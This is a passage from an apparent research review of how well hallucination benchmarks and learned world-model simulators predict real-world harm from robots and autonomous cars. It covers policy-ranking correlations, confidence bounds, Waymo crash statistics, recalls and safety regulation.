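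Ma and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They collected 324,000 short video segments from a competition with more than 100 teams, joined them into full episodes, and had people score each episode from 0 to 3. An episode with the correct outcome got 3 if the video was realistic and 2 if it wasn't. An episode with the wrong outcome got 1 or 0 on the same basis. Across the competition entries, image quality correlated strongly with this score.

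The two findings are compatible. Ma and colleagues compared different world models, and a team that builds a good one probably gets both the pictures and the movements right. Chen and colleagues compared clips from a single world model and found that sharpness did not indicate which clips were wrong. The competition score also rewards realistic video directly, so it was bound to correlate somewhat with image quality.

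Some measures in the competition favoured bad simulators. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45 with the human score. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background, even though it doesn't respond to any action. The researchers' penalty for nearly static video evidently wasn't enough.

### Ranking policies is easier than estimating failure rates

A developer may use a world model to pick the best of several policies or to estimate how often one of them will fail. A simulator can be perfect at picking the best policy but poor at estimating failure rates.

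| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Real failures | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 98% | 10% | 2% |
| B | 80% | 96% | 20% | 4% |
| C | 60% | 92% | 40% | 8% |

Every failure rate is one-fifth of the correct value, even though the ranking is correct, the Pearson correlation is 1, and MMRV (the measure of ranking mistakes described earlier) is 0.

### How well do world models rank robot policies?

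Choromanski and colleagues used a simulator based on Google's video model Veo 2 to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot. Their report draws on more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones.

They also tested the best version after adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up to the scene. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce success the most and the toys the least. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Both figures come from only a handful of conditions. Each test lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos.

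*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match with real robots, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies in 540 evaluations. However, its world model replayed the actions that each policy had taken in the real trials, so the policies never reacted to generated frames and the test was not closed-loop. Recorded actions can also reveal the outcome, because an arm that goes back for a second grasp has probably missed the first.

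*ProWorld* ran policies in closed loop and still reached a correlation of 0.95 with real outcomes across 12 combinations of policy and task, while Ctrl-World reached 0.33 on the same combinations. Because the correlation pools different tasks, a simulator can score well partly by reflecting differences in task difficulty, which doesn't help a developer choose between two policies for the same task.

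*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by comparing five policies within each of 20 tasks and then averaging the correlations with RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. The best of seven world models reached 0.60, and the others ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Rerunning RoboTwin itself gave 0.94, so random variation explains little of the shortfall.

Ctrl-World scored only 0.17 in that test, although Shang and colleagues had found a strong correlation for it, also using RoboTwin as the reference. They tested five versions of one policy, trained on different amounts of data, while Zhang and colleagues included two other kinds of policy. The tasks may also have differed. A developer therefore can't assume that a published correlation will hold for a new set of policies.

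### A comparison with real driving

The carmaker Xiaomi has published one of the few comparisons for cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares how six versions of a driving policy ranked in a world model and in real vehicles. The two rankings matched for both examples reported, dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The paper doesn't explain the minus signs, but presumably one measure rises with good driving and the other with bad.

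With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of that size runs from about 0.24 to 0.99 by the usual approximation. The paper gives no rates of late braking for either setting, so it supports a claim about ranking but not about how often a car will brake late.

Xiaomi also trained a policy in its world model and tested it in 1,000 simulated scenes. The policy collided in 0.4% of them, compared with 1.2% for the better of two existing policies. The simulator for these tests was also learned, so the policy may have adapted partly to the simulator's errors. The training simulator limits the effect of hallucination by using a program to calculate collisions from the stored positions of road users instead of from the video. If the policy hits a pedestrian who has vanished from the video, the crash is still recorded, but it counts against the policy even though the policy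 couldn't see the pedestrian.

Other developers have published less. Waymo's announcement contains no comparison with real driving. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that tests in GAIA-3, a world model from the British company Wayve, "closely" mirror real results, but gives no correlation figure. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such simulators.

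### Why predicted failure rates are often too low

Most of the robot simulators made tasks look too easy. Both world models that Shang and colleagues used to test policies gave higher success rates than the physics simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that two world models gave higher success rates than trials on real robots, although it ran only five real trials for each policy and task.

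*ProWorld* fits a straight line to its results, which shows where the error is largest. It trains one version of the model with recordings of failed attempts and one without.

| Real success | Predicted, no failures in training | Predicted, failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 100% | 94% | 93% |

The simulator overestimates the success rates of the worst policies the most, even in the version trained on failures. A robot that never succeeds would appear to succeed in about one of every nine simulated attempts.

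*DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar pattern in an existing world model, which showed tasks as completed after failed grasps. Its own model cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. Overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points. An error of 7 points matters little when comparing policies that succeed 40% and 70% of the time, but it is far too large to tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

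The Veo-based simulator had the opposite problem and predicted success rates below the real ones, so no single correction will work for every simulator. A developer can run some real trials and fit a correction for one simulator, but this may magnify small errors. In the invented example above, real success is (predicted success − 80)/0.2, so a one-point error in the prediction becomes a five-point error after correction. The correction may also be wrong for the next policy.

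Making a world model more pessimistic isn't enough to make it trustworthy. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on new failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points but lowered the predicted value of both successful and failing actions. A model that predicts failure for every action has no optimism bias, but its predictions can't be used to distinguish good grasps from bad ones.

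The judge can also overestimate success. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o rated generated videos from 0 to 5, and in a sample of about 100, its average score was roughly one point higher than human raters'. It sometimes gave a 5 to a video in which the scene had hardly changed. In such a case, the policy and the world model could both be working correctly, and the hallucinated success would come entirely from the judge.

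### Failures in the wrong place

A learned simulator can estimate accurately how often a policy fails and still be wrong about why. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the physics simulator, 66% of its attempts failed when it tried to grasp the smallest block and 16% failed when it put a block down. In the world model DreamDojo, the corresponding figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing blocks, when the main problem was picking them up.

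The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then ran the same policy in seven world models. In 95.2% of the comparisons, the world model understated the difference. (Because every pair had a large difference, the test can't show whether world models exaggerate small ones.)

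In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models, four predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

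## How far do these scores predict harm in real use?

A hallucination score measures one step in a sequence of events that can end in an injury, so two cars with the same model and score can differ greatly in how often they injure people.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

Suppose a car uses a VLM to watch for pedestrians and has a separate emergency-braking system as a backup. The VLM can cause a serious injury by overlooking a pedestrian only if every event in this table happens. The figures are invented.

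| Step | How often | What could supply the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps in front of the car | Once an hour | Records of ordinary driving |
| The VLM misses her | 1 time in 100 | Image and question benchmarks |
| The miss changes what the car does | 1 time in 2 | Closed-loop tests |
| The backup fails to stop the car | 1 time in 100 | Tests of the whole vehicle |
| The collision injures her seriously | 1 time in 2 | Crash data for different speeds |

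Multiplying these figures gives one serious injury every 40,000 hours, or one per million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill somebody. This one kind of error would make the car almost five times as dangerous as a human driver. If the backup failed one time in 1,000, the same VLM would cause a tenth of the harm, about half the human rate.

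CHAIR, POPE and the driving question sets estimate only how often a model hallucinates. Closed-loop tests, and experiments that insert false text into a model's reasoning, help show whether a hallucination changes how the vehicle or robot moves. The benchmarks rarely include a backup that might catch the error. Most also choose their scenes for difficulty, so they can't show how often those scenes occur in real use. CARLA's driving score weights different kinds of collision, but its penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same at any speed.

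The multiplication is valid only if each figure is for cases where the earlier steps have already happened. A backup might fail in 1% of all emergencies but in 20% of those where the VLM has missed the pedestrian, because the same glare affects both cameras. The car would then cause 20 serious injuries per million miles instead of one. A radar or lidar backup might share fewer of the VLM's failures.

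The harm from invented objects has to be estimated separately from the harm from missed ones, because a model can invent a pedestrian at any moment on an empty road but can overlook one only when someone is there. If the car brakes for an invented pedestrian, the person in most danger may be in the car behind, and a backup system that can only add braking can't cancel the stop. Wu and colleagues link invented objects to collisions but don't estimate how often they lead to one.

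### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model makes no dangerous error in 1,000 independent images. Its true error rate could still be above zero. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give the formula for a test without failures:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

Here n is the number of trials, R is the chance that a single trial succeeds, and C is the confidence level. With n = 1,000 and C = 95%, R is 0.05^(1/1000), or 99.7%, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3% per image. If the true rate were higher, a model would have less than a 5% chance of passing 1,000 images without an error. At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 3/n.

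A model that receives ten frames a second processes 36,000 images an hour. At an error rate of 0.3%, it would make about 108 dangerous errors an hour, so the perfect test result doesn't rule out a model that is too dangerous to use in a car. To lower the bound to one dangerous error an hour, the model would have to process about 108,000 independent images without making one. Lowering it to one every 1,000 hours would take about 108 million images.

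The danger also depends on how the wrong frames are spread over the hour. If they are 108 separate errors of a tenth of a second each, a simple filter can remove most of them, for example by ignoring any object that doesn't appear in three consecutive frames. Independent errors at this rate would produce three false frames in a row only about once in 1,000 hours.

But a model that mistakes a poster for a pedestrian will probably make the same mistake in the next frame. The same 108 wrong frames could form a single error lasting about 11 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 150 metres. The filter wouldn't help, because the false object would pass the three-frame test. ORION's phantom car, which kept appearing at the same coordinates, was this kind of error. One long error an hour may be far more dangerous than 108 single-frame errors, even though the error rate per image is the same.

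Persistence also reduces the evidence a test provides. If the 1,000 images are 50 neighbouring frames from each of 20 clips, and the frames within a clip always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 20 independent trials and the upper bound is 14% per clip. Counting encounters instead of frames (for example, approaching a pedestrian once is one encounter, however many frames it takes) avoids much of this problem and gives a figure that can be used in the table above.

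No formula can correct for test scenes that don't represent real use. A bound calculated from daytime images of Boston applies only to daytime streets in Boston, just as KnowNo's guarantee applies only to cases like those used to calibrate it.

The same uncertainty affects robot trials, which are usually far fewer. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts has an observed success rate of 90%, but the 95% interval for its true rate is roughly 70% to 97% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples). At 50 grasps a day, it could fail anywhere from one or two times to 15. A second robot that succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts has an interval of 53% to 89%, so 20 attempts each are too few to tell which robot is better. If the first robot succeeded in 180 of 200 attempts, its interval would narrow to 85% to 93%.

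Even then, a failed grasp that leaves a mug on the table counts the same as one that drops a knife.

### How many miles would be enough?

Harm can be measured directly by driving complete cars on the road and counting crashes. Kalra and Paddock used 2013 US crash rates to calculate how far the cars would have to drive.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
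|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring death rates takes so many miles because deaths are rare, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Smaller improvements take even more driving to prove, and showing that a car causes 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

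Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before selling a car. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators can revise as evidence arrives. They warned that even these methods might not establish whether a car is safe before it is sold. Software updates make this harder to establish, because miles driven by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

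### What Waymo's crash record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the Google project that became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its number of crashes with the number estimated for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
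|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, per million miles | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Any reported injury, per million miles | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Injury crashes involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crashes of one vehicle's front into another's rear | 169 | 88 |

The published percentages imply that Waymo had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% interval around a count of three extends to about nine, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock, whose longest distances were for proving small reductions in deaths. Waymo's reduction is large and includes serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. At the national death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, too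 few for a precise comparison of deaths alone.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but independent work supports it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. An earlier version of Waymo's analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

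Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The human figures also exclude freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates have little snow. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the US government doesn't require companies to report their mileage and other companies don't publish it.

None of these figures is a hallucination rate, because Waymo sorts crashes by type and outcome, not by what went wrong in the software. A car that brakes for an imaginary pedestrian risks being hit from behind, and rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. They are also the type with the smallest reduction, at 48%. But the count includes crashes in which an inattentive driver hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, and Waymo doesn't separate these from crashes caused by braking for something that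 isn't there.

To match police records, Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which something touches its vehicle. If a Waymo vehicle brakes when nothing is there and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison excludes that crash. The crash count also omits hallucinations that a backup corrects or that happen on an empty street.

Waymo's crash record sets an upper limit on how often hallucination causes injury crashes in its cars. If they have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes, hallucination can't be causing more than that. This limit may be more useful to a passenger than any benchmark score. But it applies to Waymo's whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of streets. It wouldn't apply to another company's cars, even if they used a VLM with an excellent POPE score. Household robots seem to have no comparable public record.

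### Recalls and investigations

Regulators have documented cars that braked unnecessarily and cars that hit things they should have avoided. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 US cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two chips, which disrupted the networks that processed the camera images. The cars reacted to vehicles that weren't there, which is a hallucination in the everyday sense, though it occurred without a foundation model.

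More recently, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 driverless vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query in November 2026 into whether the software fix had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

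The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. In Austin, one did so while a student was crossing. A car that stops has probably detected something, so it seems more likely that the software got the rule wrong or misjudged when it was safe to go than that it missed the bus. The software might therefore pass an object-presence test. A closed-loop test in which a school bus stays stopped for a minute would be more likely to reveal the fault.

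NHTSA is also investigating Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Texas. *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* describes videos in which Avride cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopping traffic and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. Safety operators were on board in every case, and NHTSA knew of one injury. The software may have missed the stationary objects, or it may have detected them and misjudged the gap.

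Stopping out of caution can also cause problems. During a San Francisco blackout that darkened the traffic signals, some Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked traffic, Smart Cities Dive reports. Declining to proceed without a working signal would count as good abstention in a question set, but it may be the wrong choice when a fire engine is behind the car.

None of the accounts of the Waymo and Avride cases states whether a foundation model was involved or attributes a crash to a hallucination by one. This is weak evidence that such crashes don't happen, because most foundation models in driving research have never controlled a car in traffic. Investigators can also see from a video what a car did, but they need the developer's internal records to determine whether it detected the object.

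### What safety rules require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software fault. A VLM that reports a pedestrian who isn't there may have no such malfunction. Its error fits better under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the risks they find and justify accepting those that remain.

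Mahawatta Dona and colleagues argue that driving features based on VLMs fall outside safety standards such as ISO 21448, because the standards give little concrete guidance on testing them. "Outside" seems too strong for ISO 21448, since perception errors are one of its main subjects, but it doesn't specify an acceptable CHAIR or POPE score.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument that a system is safe. The standard lists what the argument must cover but sets no pass marks, and it requires developers to keep checking the argument against evidence from the road.

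In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that take a similar approach to cars that do all the driving themselves. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that such a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must support its safety case with simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single method is enough. It must also report safety incidents after launch. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, which should matter for any developer that relies on a learned world model. A UN session report published by GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

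One of the two new instruments, a regulation for approving vehicles, is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object, according to a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the countries object.

In the United States, the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2026), or SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies wouldn't have to submit the safety case routinely. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that it was still unclear whether the House committee responsible would agree on a general bill for autonomous vehicles. Another committee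 had voted 62 to 2 for a separate transport bill with rules for commercial autonomous vehicles.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues say that a VLM used as a safety component in a car must meet them, and offer their count of invented and missed objects as part of the evidence that it does. Their claim probably overstates the Act's direct effect on cars, because Article 2 exempts vehicles that need EU type approval from most of these requirements and leaves vehicle legislation to take them into account.

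### A hallucination score inside a safety case

A safety case can use a hallucination score as evidence for one step in the chain. Suppose a developer claims that a missed pedestrian will lead to a collision in fewer than one in a million encounters. Testing that directly would take about three million independent encounters without a collision.

The developer could instead test two steps separately. In the first test, the VLM detects the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent encounters, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1%. In the second, engineers delete the pedestrian from the VLM's output in 3,000 other encounters, and the backup stops the car every time. The upper bound on the backup's failure rate after a miss is then also 0.1%. Multiplying the two gives one in a million from 6,000 encounters. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the developer can have at least 90% confidence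 that both hold.)

This is a large saving, but it depends on deleting pedestrians in the conditions where real misses happen. Those misses will be concentrated in glare, rain and darkness, where the backup may also be weaker. If the engineers delete pedestrians only on sunny days, they will measure the wrong failure rate, and the one-in-a-million figure could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

To predict harm in real use, a score would need to count missed encounters instead of wrong words or frames, and the test scenes would have to match the streets and weather where the car will operate. The developer would also have to repeat the test for each new version of the model. Most published scores meet none of these conditions because researchers designed them to compare models. After launch, the developer could track how often the vision-language model and the lidar disagree about an object,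 and investigate if that rate exceeds the one assumed in the safety case.

### Choosing a model or vouching for it

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues see their test mainly as a way to choose between models before installing one, and it works fairly well for the models they tested. Once the developer has decided which errors matter, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5-preview is easy to detect with 1,000 images. For a comparison, the error rates in the test also don't need to match those in real driving exactly, as long as the model that does better in the test also does better on the road.

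As models improve, benchmarks become less useful for choosing the safer one, so the choice is hardest between models good enough to consider putting in a car. Suppose one model makes a dangerous error in 0.2% of images and another in 0.1%. In 1,000 images, the expected counts are two errors and one, and the worse model could easily score better. Telling them apart reliably would take about 23,500 independent images for each model (for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Labeling errors could also outnumber the models' errors.

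The opposing view is that benchmarks create false assurance, and the arithmetic above supports it. A model that makes no dangerous errors in 1,000 test images could still make 108 an hour. Learned simulators can also create false assurance, because they can rank policies correctly while predicting only a fraction of their real failures.

Improving a model's score could make drivers less likely to catch its remaining errors. IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars tend to lose attention, and that many trust the systems too much. If a model makes half as many errors but the driver, seeing fewer of them, becomes twice as likely to miss each one, the number of uncorrected errors stays the same.

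False assurance comes from how people use the scores, and giving up the tests wouldn't fix it. Without them, a developer would learn what a model misses from crashes. A poor score is more conclusive than a good one. If a VLM overlooks a third of nearby pedestrians in clear daylight, the backup would have to catch so many that the developer has good reason to reject the VLM for that job. Overlooking none in 1,000 images would only give the developer a reason to begin testing it in a whole vehicle.
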